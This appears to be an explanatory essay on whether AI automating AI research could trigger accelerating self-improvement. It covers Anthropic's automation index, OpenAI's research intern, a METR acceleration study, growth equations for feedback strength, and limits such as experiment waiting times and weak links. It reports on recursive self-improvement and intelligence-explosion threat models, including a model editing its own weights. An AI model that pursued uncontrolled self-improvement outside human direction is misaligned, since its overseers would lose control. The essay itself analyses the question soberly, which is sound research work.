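The feedback is small. Suppose that a team finds savings worth 1% in its first year, and that its speed is proportional to its computing power. (This assumption overstates the feedback, since people also have to think, write tests and check results.) In the second year the team has 1% more computing power, so it finds savings of 1.01% instead of 1%. The first saving has produced an extra 0.01%, a hundredth of its own size, which would in turn produce another 0.0001%, and so on.

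If the team kept searching every year and savings never became harder to find, the annual saving would reach 2% in about 50 years. But savings do become harder to find. For example, after the first improvement to a kernel that takes up 5% of training time, less than 5% remains to be saved there.

Many small savings can still add up to fast progress. At the 700-fold rate estimated by Cunningham and colleagues, AI developers improve their algorithms by 1% about every four days. AlphaEvolve's 1% saving in Gemini's training therefore equaled about four days of ordinary progress. Automation would have to affect a much larger part of the work to change the overall rate.

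### How much AI research is automated

Anthropic has tried to measure this with its R&D Automation Index, which covers the research and engineering behind its AI systems. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, where AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

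To build the index, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude investigated how people carried out the tasks and how much AI they used, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings. Anthropic therefore relied on its own product to evaluate that product, and mistakes shared by the two models could affect the result.

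More fundamentally, a share of tasks doesn't translate directly into speed. If the 26% of tasks that Claude leads used to take 26% of everyone's time and now took none, with nothing else changed, the work as a whole would be about 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be higher, because Claude also helps with most of the other tasks, or lower, because people still supervise the ones it leads. Some of the tasks might not have existed without Claude. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says employees now take on work they would otherwise have skipped, such as clearing up old problems in the code.

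Anthropic's most dramatic result comes from a narrower test. The company gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

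The 52-fold gain depends heavily on how inefficient the code was to start with, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up in real training, where gains can be much smaller, as AlphaEvolve's result shows. Experts had already done much work on Gemini's training code, so AlphaEvolve's 23% improvement to one part of it was impressive, but it made the whole only 1% faster. Anthropic's test does show that models have become much better at this kind of optimization, since every model gets the same task.

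Measures of employees' output fall somewhere in between. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024, which Anthropic says almost certainly exaggerates the gain in productivity. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI, though Anthropic thinks the real figure was somewhat lower. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is also cautious about such surveys, and its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) cites METR's own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers.

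Anthropic has also tested whether Claude can choose the next step in a research session. The company found 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, gave Claude the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which had access to how the session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's in 64% of cases. Because Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when the researcher did badly, this result doesn't show that Claude has better judgment than a person. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were rated higher only about 20% of the time.

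In another experiment, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between a poor result and the best possible one. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 cumulative hours of work, for about $18,000. People had chosen the question and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't carry over cleanly to the large models Anthropic sells.

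### OpenAI's research intern

According to *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (卡皮巴拉在硅谷, 2026), OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern" and that a fully automated AI researcher would follow by March 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, with people directing it and still setting the priorities.

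OpenAI's own later figures suggest that this intern needs a lot of supervision. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports the company's estimates, from a November report, of how often its agents completed real research and engineering tasks by themselves. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. An agent that fails most day-long tasks would presumably fail more often on tasks lasting several days, unless people broke the work into pieces or helped along the way.

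Better models might explain only part of the rise. OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and the company says changes in those choices could also have contributed. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), technologist and science-fiction writer Ramez Naam concluded from OpenAI's earlier data that performance on real research tasks was flat. The November figures make that conclusion harder to maintain. But better performance on selected tasks is not the same as faster research as a whole, which was his larger concern.

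OpenAI also scores its models on a self-improvement index, which covers tasks such as debugging research systems and running machine learning experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9%, up from 41.7% for GPT-5.5. 虎嗅网's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026) points out that these figures are hard to interpret because OpenAI hasn't published the full set of tasks or how it weights them.

Many of the important ideas still come from people. Infobae reports that the researchers responsible for GPT-6 Astra's initial training credited people with every central idea they named, while AI helped implement them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding assistant. One said his main idea worked well only after the assistant suggested a change. Researchers working on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people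 with all the ideas they named.

An independent test supports the same conclusion. Kirgis and co-authors (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, using GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome. Two cases can't establish a general success rate, and newer models might do better, but these cases show that an agent can write working code, run all the experiments and still not produce research that an expert accepts.

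### Has AI progress become faster?

If automated research were already having a large effect, better models should be arriving faster. METR looked for this at Anthropic in an 11-week study with access to confidential data and unreleased models. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before, according to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. It estimated that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, though the estimate is very uncertain. On those figures, Anthropic's progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

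This 1.9-fold gain is the best evidence so far that the loop has sped something up. It goes beyond Anthropic's earlier finding of no sustained doubling in its pace, although it is still just short of a doubling. It is much smaller than the 4-fold figure from the staff survey or the 52-fold one from the training-code test, as one would expect if computing, experiments and human decisions also limit progress.

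Outsiders can't check much of the evidence. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that Anthropic commissioned the study and redacted the evidence METR considered most useful, saying it might help competitors. The company was also about to go public, at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. Anthropic therefore had an obvious interest in the result, though this doesn't show that METR was wrong.

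Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, shows less sign of a recent change. The best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Since then it has risen fairly steadily, by about 14 or 15 points a year, even though AI wrote far more of the companies' code in 2026 than in 2024.

METR's result and Epoch's could both be correct. Epoch follows the best released model from any company, so one company can speed up while the frontier as a whole doesn't. METR also saw models that Anthropic hadn't released. Cunningham and colleagues describe another possibility, in which AI gets much better at narrow tasks like optimizing AI software while its broader abilities don't improve as much. In that case, a loop inside AI companies might accelerate for some time with little benefit to the rest of science.

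A constant number of points per year doesn't necessarily mean constant progress, since nobody knows how much a point is worth. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point has recently made AI research about 9% more productive, and they think the effect has been getting stronger. They calculate that a self-sustaining acceleration would require 15%. The 9% estimate relies on productivity gains reported by engineers, so it is too high if engineers overstate those gains.

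### Do the improvements build on one another?

For a loop to speed up by itself, each improved system has to be better at making the next improvement, which is harder to demonstrate than a single success. In July 2026 the startup Weco reported that an AI agent had spent eight days rewriting another agent's code and had beaten a version people had worked on for two years. The run produced seven successive improvements, and the final version also did better on tasks it had not seen. But Weco had not shown that the improved agent was any better at improving other agents, according to 虎嗅网.

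In a November preprint from six American universities, Jiajun Fan and colleagues let a language model edit its own weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. The best edit raised its score on unseen math problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that most sessions ended without a submitted edit and that every session started again from the original weights, so the gains never accumulated.

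*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026) reviewed the research up to September. Wen found that some systems had, in limited settings, become better at producing later improvements, but he concluded that nobody had yet established reliably accelerating self-improvement.

### Engineers and Moore's law

The economist Robin Hanson anticipated part of this problem in 1998. He observed that computers and better communications had in effect been making engineers much smarter for decades, yet Moore's law had not accelerated. The engineers' design tasks had become harder over the same period.

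Automating whole tasks might seem to change this. A company whose tools double every engineer's productivity is still limited by how many engineers it can hire. If software can do the whole task, the company can add software workers by renting more computers. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at any one time on its main internal platform in August 2026, according to Mint. Better chips and algorithms then increase both the number of software workers and their speed.

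Chip companies have long automated whole tasks. Intel's engineers laid out the company's first microprocessor, which had 2,300 transistors, largely by hand in 1970 and 1971. By the 1990s, software could turn a description of what a chip should do into a detailed circuit and decide where the parts should go. Moore's law continued at roughly the same pace. Chips became far more complicated, and companies needed more people for the jobs the software couldn't do.

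This history doesn't mean the feedback was weak. Nobody could have laid out a billion transistors by hand, so without automation Moore's law would probably have slowed decades ago. Better computers and a growing number of researchers seem to have roughly offset the increasing difficulty of improving chips.

AI agents could take on new tasks as they arise, whereas earlier design software did particular jobs, and people had to write new programs whenever a different kind of job became important. The speedup would still depend on how much work remains for people. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the other 10% at their old speed, the work would go ten times as fast. If people did only 1%, it would go a hundred times as fast. At Anthropic, human review of AI-written code has already become a bottleneck, and people still choose most of the research goals. Automating those jobs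 too would remove a limit that applied throughout the history of Moore's law.

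## When a feedback loop accelerates and when it fades

Automating those jobs would make AI research faster, but the pace wouldn't necessarily keep rising, because each improvement can also make the next one harder to find. Economists weigh the two effects with an equation:

growth rate of *A* = θ · *S*^λ · *A*^(−β)

*A* is the level of technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip, *S* is the research input, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace. λ measures how much extra research helps. If λ is 1, doubling research doubles growth. If λ is 0.5, doubling research raises growth by only 41%, which can happen when researchers duplicate one another's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, every doubling of *A* halves the growth that a given amount of research produces.

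### Research by people

When people do the research, *S* depends mainly on their number and funding. If research effort rises by a steady percentage each year, the growth rate of *A* settles at λ/β times that percentage. If technology grew faster than this, problems would get harder more quickly than effort increased and growth would slow, while growth below this rate would speed up.

The ratio λ/β is the feedback strength, *r*. It is the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of the research behind it. (Strictly, this means all the research done so far, but when yearly effort grows steadily the total grows at the same rate.)

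Moore's law has a high *r*, about 5. Figures from Bloom and colleagues imply that chip density doubled about 21.5 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort rose 18-fold, or 4.2 doublings. Research effort grew by about 7% a year because companies spent more. With an *r* of 5, that produced growth in chip density of about 35% a year, enough to double it every two years. The high *r* made chips improve quickly, but the improvement did not accelerate because chips that were millions of times denser did not bring millions of times more research.

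### Research by machines

The result changes if machines do the research. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), AI software may differ from earlier feedback loops, such as the one in chip design, because the AI systems themselves would do more of the work on the next generation.

Suppose AI systems do all of it on a fixed stock of computers. If a software improvement halves the computing that each AI researcher needs, the same machines can run twice as many of them. *S* then rises in proportion to *A*, and putting *A* in place of *S* in the equation gives

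growth rate of *A* ∝ *A*^(λ−β).

If λ is larger than β, or equivalently if *r* is above 1, the growth rate rises as technology improves. If *r* is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if *r* is below 1, growth fades.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with AI researchers who each write one paper a month. At first there is only one, which takes two months to write the two papers needed to double the efficiency of its own software. The same computers can then run two researchers. If the next doubling requires six papers, they need three months. If the one after that requires 18, four researchers need four and a half months. Each doubling takes longer than the last, even though the number of researchers keeps growing.

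If each doubling instead requires only 50% more papers than the last, the second requires three papers and takes two researchers a month and a half, and the third takes just over a month. Ideas are still getting harder to find, but the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty. The doubling times add up to eight months, so the formula reaches infinity after eight months. The dividing line between speeding up and slowing down is a doubling of the papers required each time, because the number of researchers also doubles.

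In these examples *A* measures how efficiently AI does a fixed kind of work, so they describe an explosion in the amount of research labor, not in intelligence, as Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He treats such models as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

### How fast the doublings come

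The table shows what the equation implies when machines do all the research and technology starts out growing at 5% a year.

| λ − β | First doubling | Second | Third | Tenth | Formula reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11.7 years | 8.3 years | 5.9 years | 6 months | After 40 years |
| 0.1 | 13.4 years | 12.5 years | 11.7 years | 7.2 years | After 200 years |
| 0 | 13.9 years | 13.9 years | 13.9 years | 13.9 years | Never |
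| −0.5 | 16.6 years | 23.4 years | 33.1 years | 375 years | Never |

In the first row, each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.5, or 1.41, so the next doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before. The infinite series of doubling times, 11.7 + 8.3 + 5.9 + ..., adds up to 40 years. In general, the time to infinity is 1/(starting growth rate × (λ − β)), which here is 1/(0.05 × 0.5) = 40 years.

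Growth also accelerates in the second row, but the acceleration would be hard to recognize. After 30 years, technology would be at 5.1 times its starting level, compared with 4.5 times under plain exponential growth. After a century, growth would have risen only from 5% to 10% a year.

The feedback strength determines whether growth accelerates, but not how quickly. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, *r* is 2 and the formula reaches infinity after 40 years. If λ is 0.2 and β is 0.1, *r* is also 2, but the formula takes 200 years. In the second case, ideas become only slightly harder to find, but extra researchers also add little.

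### Why nothing real becomes infinite

In the first row, each doubling takes 29% of the time remaining before year 40. With one day left, the next doubling would take seven hours. With one second left, it would take about 0.3 seconds, and the machines would have to devise, test and install an improvement in that time.

Ord calls the time one pass around the loop takes the generation time. If this time cannot fall below some minimum, however short, only a limited number of improvements can happen before any given date, and their combined effect is finite even if each one is enormous. A finite-time singularity would therefore require the generation time to shrink toward zero.

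Ord also shows that the date in the last column depends on the form of the equation. In the table's accelerating cases, each doubling of technology raises the growth rate by the same percentage. If each doubling instead raised it by the same amount, growth would still be faster than exponential, but technology would never reach infinity. This happens in the earlier example, where the doublings took 10 years, 5, 3.3 and so on. The usual equation excludes such cases because it allows only powers of *A*, and every power that gives faster-than-exponential growth also makes technology reach infinity at a finite date.

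The earlier part of the curve can still be correct even though its endpoint is impossible. In the first row, technology could follow the curve until year 39 and then hit a physical limit. It would by then be 1,600 times its starting level, compared with seven times under exponential growth.

In Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the computer scientist Ed Felten objected that almost nothing in nature or human affairs grows faster than exponentially. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied in a comment that the human population once did, as its growth rate rose from about 0.001% a year to 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. He agreed that growth rates couldn't rise forever, but thought most people would call it a singularity if economic growth rose far above today's rate, such as to 10% or 100% a year.

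The economist Michael Kremer explained this history in 1993 with a loop similar to the one in the equation, but with people instead of machines. Better technology fed more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop stopped accelerating when richer families began to have fewer children, because extra output no longer produced a matching number of extra people. Machines that do research could let extra output produce more researchers again, since a company can buy more machines.

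### Estimates of the feedback strength

For the economy as a whole, *r* seems to be well below 1. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity in the United States fell by about 5% a year. Technology, measured by total factor productivity, grew by roughly 1.6% a year. If λ is 1, β is the ratio of these two rates, or about 3, so *r* is about a third. If machines did all the research and growth started at 5% a year, the first doubling would take 30 years, the second 120 and the third 480.

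Estimates for software are higher. Forethought collected several from Epoch AI, all of how quickly researchers found more efficient methods. The first two rows of the table use figures from Bloom and colleagues, and the rest come from Forethought.

| Technology | Estimated *r* |
|---|---|
| US economy | About 0.3 |
| Transistors per chip | About 5 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 1.1 |
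| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability (finding whether a set of logical conditions can all hold) | 3.5 |

Forethought gives most weight to image recognition because it is closest to today's AI. Epoch's range for it runs from 0.8 to 2.4, so *r* could still be above or below 1. The estimate also concerns the computing needed to train a system, whereas the simple loop depends on the computing needed to run one.

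Forethought then adjusts the estimates. Combining better training with other improvements, such as making trained models run faster, might raise *r* by up to a factor of two. New abilities, which measures of efficiency mostly miss, might raise it by another factor of two. This gives a best guess of about 1 to 4. But researchers made all these improvements while their computers were also getting much more powerful. With fixed hardware, they could run fewer new experiments, so Forethought lowers its range to about 0.5 to 2. These adjustments are informed guesses, about as large as the differences they are meant to explain.

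Suppose λ is 1 and software first doubles in a month. If *r* is 2, the top of the final range, the next doublings take about 21 days and 15 days, and the formula reaches infinity in less than three and a half months. If *r* is 0.5, the bottom of the range, the doublings take one month, two months and four months, and software is 13 times better after a year. Software can therefore improve a lot in a year even if the loop is fading. With *r* at 0.7, Forethought calculates a 30-fold improvement in a little under a year, which is perhaps about as fast as the best AI systems improve now with the help of extra hardware.

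How researchers account for hardware matters so much because of how they estimate *r*. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that the conventional method compares how fast algorithms have improved with how fast research inputs have grown. If algorithms improved faster, *r* is above 1. Counting only people as research input therefore credits them with improvements that depended on bigger computers.

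Cunningham and colleagues combine researchers, computers for experiments and computers that run AI assistants into a single measure of research input, giving more weight to the inputs on which companies spend more. They estimate that this combined input and the efficiency of algorithms have each roughly tripled every year, which makes *r* about 1. This agrees with the middle of Forethought's range, which is somewhat reassuring, but an estimate of about 1 doesn't show whether the feedback loop in AI research would accelerate or fade.

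### Hanson's one-time jump

Robin Hanson objected in 1998 that faster thinking would cause a one-time jump in progress rather than an explosion, and the equation gives the conditions under which he is right.

Suppose researchers suddenly think ten times as fast, and their speed then stays at that level. Research input rises tenfold, and if λ is 1, so does the growth rate. But researchers also reach harder problems ten times as quickly, so growth gradually returns to its old rate. Technology ends up 10^*r* times as advanced as it would otherwise have been. That is a factor of only 2.2 if *r* is a third, as in the economy as a whole, but 100,000 if *r* is 5, as for chips. Hanson is right in both cases, although the second jump would look like an explosion to anyone living through it.

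If better technology also makes the machines think faster, the first jump causes more. With *r* at a third, the first jump raises technology by a factor of 10^(1/3), which raises thinking speed by the same factor. This raises technology by a further factor of 10^(1/9), then 10^(1/27), and so on. The exponents add up to one half, so technology ends up about 3.2 times as advanced instead of 2.2. Hanson's conclusion still holds because each jump is smaller than the last.

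He is wrong if thinking speed keeps rising in proportion to technology and *r* is 1 or more. If *r* is exactly 1, a tenfold increase in thinking speed makes exponential growth permanently faster, by a factor of ten when λ is 1. If *r* is above 1, each jump causes a larger one. The loop would then accelerate even without the initial tenfold boost, which only brings the end closer. In the first row of the earlier table, where λ could be 1 and β 0.5, the boost would shorten the 40 years to four.

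Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar conclusion using a number like the reproduction number of an infection. It measures how many equal improvements in the next generation of systems result from each small improvement in AI. Improvements multiply if the number is above one and die out if it is below one. The number depends on how much AI could help research, how much of that help survives testing, training and deployment, and how quickly further progress gets harder. Extra money or researchers can speed up progress without changing the number, because they make AI's help and the harder problems arrive sooner by the same factor.

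Development time also limits how fast improvements multiply. If each improvement leads to 1.5 equal ones and a new generation takes a year to build, the effect of an improvement can grow by at most 50% a year, however fast the researchers think. Progress can also become so hard that each improvement again leads to less than one equal improvement. Burtsev therefore expects that the multiplication may be temporary unless somebody finds a new approach with more room for improvement. Seen from long afterward, a temporary explosion would also be a one-time jump, though possibly a very large one.

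Hanson's objection concerns speed, but his own later models, which include buying and copying machine minds, suggest a different result. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites Sandberg as concluding that growth would probably become extremely rapid, both in these models and in standard growth theory, if some kind of mind became cheap to copy.

### When output buys more computers

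So far the number of computers has been fixed, but revenue from AI can buy more of them. If each doubling of software efficiency *A* also doubled the number of computers, research input would double twice. The loop would then accelerate if *r* were above 0.5, the bottom of Forethought's range.

The effect could be much stronger if machines replaced people throughout the economy as well as in research. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) argues that standard models generally predict explosive growth once reinvesting output can increase the supply of labor. A factory could use its profits to buy twice as many machines that do the work of people, but it couldn't use those profits to double the number of adults in a year.

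For example, suppose output is proportional to technology times the number of machines, and people always spend the same share of output on more machines. Let λ be 1 and β be 3, which is roughly the value for the whole economy and made the earlier loop fade. Once the equations settle into their new path, each doubling of the machines raises technology by about 19%. Each machine then produces 19% more, so the stock of machines grows 19% faster and the next doubling takes 16% less time. If the stock starts out growing at 5% a year, the first three doublings take 12.7, 10.7 and 9.0 years, and the stock becomes infinite under the formula after 80 years.

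In this economy, growth would accelerate at any positive *r*, since even a small gain in technology makes every machine more productive. This requires that machines can do every kind of work and that no necessary input, such as land or energy, runs short. The example also ignores machines wearing out.

If people still did much of the ordinary production, the result could reverse. Suppose machines did all the research, but doubling their number raised output by only 26% because there weren't enough people to work alongside them. Output per machine would fall by 37%. To offset that, technology would have to rise by at least 59% with each doubling, which requires *r* above two-thirds. With *r* at a third, technology would rise by 26% at most, and growth would fade.

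The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones derived conditions of this kind in a 2017 paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, which Cunningham and colleagues regard as the foundation of economic research on self-improving AI. In some of the paper's cases, economic growth explodes even though machines never take over every task.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to several kinds of research that help one another. Better software can speed up chip design, and better chips can speed up software research. Suppose a 1% improvement in either field leads to a further 0.7% in the same field and 0.4% in the other. Neither field could sustain an acceleration alone, because each gain would lead to a smaller one. But if both improve by 1%, each then gains 0.7% from its own progress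 and 0.4% from the other's, for a total of 1.1%, and the gain after that is larger still. By the same arithmetic, as Burtsev shows, several AI laboratories that learn from one another could accelerate as a group even if none of them could do so alone.

Davidson and colleagues also include the loop through the economy, in which higher output pays for more research. They find that growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of research in other fields leads to a finite-time singularity within six years. Fully automating software research is the more demanding condition, since Anthropic's index found no fully automated work.

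### Whether the present loop is strong enough

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI has already reached what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems can speed up AI progress with no increase in human researchers, training computers or other outside inputs. They multiply three quantities: the return to research (*r*), the amount by which each improvement in AI raises research productivity, and the amount by which more efficient algorithms improve AI. If the product is above 1, the loop accelerates by itself.

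Each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on Epoch's Capabilities Index. With *r* at 1, those 4.5 points would have to double research productivity, which requires a gain of roughly 15% per point, the threshold mentioned earlier. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which dates from February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that Claude makes them about four times as productive. That is two doublings in 16 points, which gives the earlier estimate of about 9% per point.

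On these figures, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency produces only about 0.56 of a doubling in research productivity, so the loop can't sustain an acceleration. The gains would shrink with each round but still add up to about 2.3 times the original improvement.

The conclusion depends heavily on uncertain inputs. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms have become three times as efficient each year, but they list one estimate of ten times. With that estimate and everything else unchanged, *r* would rise from 1 to 2.1 and the strength of the loop from 0.56 to almost 1.2, enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

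However, the fourfold productivity gain is very likely too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say. If the gain were twofold, the loop's strength would be only about 0.28, or 0.59 with the faster estimate of algorithmic progress. Research input may also have grown faster than they assume, which would lower *r*. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by coding assistants had risen 100-fold in six months.

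Their calculation also leaves out the loop through revenue and investment. A single company can benefit from that loop long before AI visibly affects national output. Including it would strengthen the total feedback, though Cunningham and colleagues expect it to work more slowly than the loop through software.

They also think the central quantity is rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. A company could measure it by randomly assigning a new model to some research teams and the previous one to others. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so on their estimates the loop at Anthropic would sustain itself if switching to the newer model made research 15% more productive. They know of almost no direct evidence of how large that gain is.

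## Experiments, waiting times and other limits on speed

How much a better AI model speeds up research depends partly on how much of the research time is spent waiting. An engineer who writes code twice as fast still has to wait for a test to finish, and a biologist still has to wait for cells to grow. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, described the general problem in 1967 while discussing machines with many processors, where adding processors speeds up only the parts of a program that can run in parallel.

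Suppose researchers do a share *p* of a project *s* times faster and the rest at the old speed. Amdahl's law says that the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If one part of a project takes 80% of the time and becomes ten times faster, the project takes 20% + 8% = 28% of its old time, so it is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if that part took no time, the project would be only 5 times as fast.

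### A proof, a battery and a drug

In 1992 the mathematician Thomas Hales began trying to prove the Kepler conjecture, which says that no way of stacking equal balls is denser than a greengrocer's pyramid of oranges. He announced a proof in 1998, and in 2003 the journal's referees reported that they were 99% certain it was right. The proof took about six years and the checking five, so a machine that found the proof instantly would have made the project only 2.2 times as fast. Hales then led an effort to verify the proof by computer, which was completed in 2014. AI systems can now do comparable work in days, so for proofs *p* is getting close to 1.

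Making a new material involves more waiting. When Microsoft and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory looked for a new battery electrolyte, the material that carries charge inside a battery, software cut 32 million candidates to 18 in about 80 hours. Microsoft estimated that this screening would have taken two decades by older methods. The whole project, including making a candidate and testing it in a battery, took nearly nine months, so an infinitely fast computer would have saved only roughly 1% of the time. Computers had already provided almost all the speed-up they could, as they had in the design of Moderna's vaccine.

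For drugs, a standard set of durations comes from Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly, who published them in 2010.

| Stage | Years |
|---|---|
| Finding and refining a molecule | 4.5 |
| Laboratory and animal safety tests | 1 |
| Trials in people | 6.5 |
| Regulatory review | 1.5 |
| Total | 13.5 |

Computers help most directly with the first stage. If that stage were ten times faster, the whole program would be 1.4 times as fast, and if it were instant, the program would be 1.5 times as fast. The AI drug company Insilico Medicine says it took about 18 months to go from choosing a target to having a candidate drug for a lung disease. If the first stage took 18 months and the other stages took as long as before, the program would still take 10.5 years.

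### More's objection

The philosopher Max More argued against the singularity in 1998. He wrote that a mind that worked like a human one but much faster would still have to run experiments and wait for the results, and would still need money and the cooperation of slower people and companies. He thought a few such minds would hardly change the world. Millions of them working together would bring impressively quick improvements, but he expected a surge rather than a sudden break with the past.

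To a mind that thinks a thousand times as fast as a person, a week-long experiment on cells in a dish would seem to take 19 years. It could spend that time planning for every possible outcome, so its next experiment would probably be better than one a human would choose after a weekend's thought. But it would learn nothing new about the cells until the week was over.

More's argument shows that there is a limit but not where it is. If thinking takes up most of the time between experiments, much faster thought could speed up science a great deal before waiting takes up most of the time. He also made an exception for a world that already had advanced robots and molecular manufacturing, since physical work would then be faster too.

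### Weak links

Economists call the steps that hold back a process its weak links. Today's desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive (Jones 2026, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*). Computers invert matrices extremely quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

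Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use a more general formula than Amdahl's. It depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how well plenty of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another. If σ is below 1, every task is essential. Suppose machines can do tasks that make up a share *a* of total costs in unlimited amounts, while the work done on the other tasks stays the same. The formula then implies that output rises by a factor of

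(1/(1 − *a*))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

When σ is 0.5, this is the limit in Amdahl's law, with shares of cost in place of shares of time. Other values of σ give very different limits.

| σ | Half the work becomes unlimited | 80% becomes unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.19 times | 1.5 times |
| 0.25 | 1.26 times | 1.7 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 5 times |
| 0.8 | 16 times | 625 times |
| 0.9 | 512 times | About 2 million times |
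| 1 or more | No limit | No limit |

Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports one of Jones's illustrations, in which AI replaces all cognitive labor, which makes up half of the economy's inputs. GDP rises by just 19%, matching the first row of the table. With σ at 0.5, GDP would double. It could also rise further if people whose work had been automated moved to tasks that were still scarce.

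Jones and Tonetti simulate how automation might spread through both ordinary production and research. If automation continues at its historical pace, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, their formula gives infinite incomes around 2060. Growth accelerates in both cases because automation produces ideas that lead to more automation, but it explodes only when machines take over the last weak links. The numbers are preliminary. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to estimate which tasks companies had automated in the past, and they call this step heroic.

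Bayesian Investor, a blogger, expects automation to come sooner than Jones does, and mainly for that reason forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040 in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), compared with 13% in the fastest scenario Jones considers. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes the disagreement between the two camps largely to how seriously they take weak links. A process with one human step is slow however good the other steps are, so a growth forecast depends heavily on when the last human step is automated.

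Economists have applied the same idea to research. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, concludes that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, instead multiplies four factors, which represent finding questions, generating ideas, designing solutions and testing them. He adds that a bottleneck at any stage constrains the whole process. But in a product of four factors, a tenfold gain in ideas raises the total tenfold even if testing doesn't improve at all. This is the case in the bottom row of the table, where no bottleneck is a hard limit. The answer depends largely on the formula, so it matters what happens when one stage of a real process suddenly speeds up.

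### Writing code and shipping it

Software is a good test because programmers leave a dated record of almost every step. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier.

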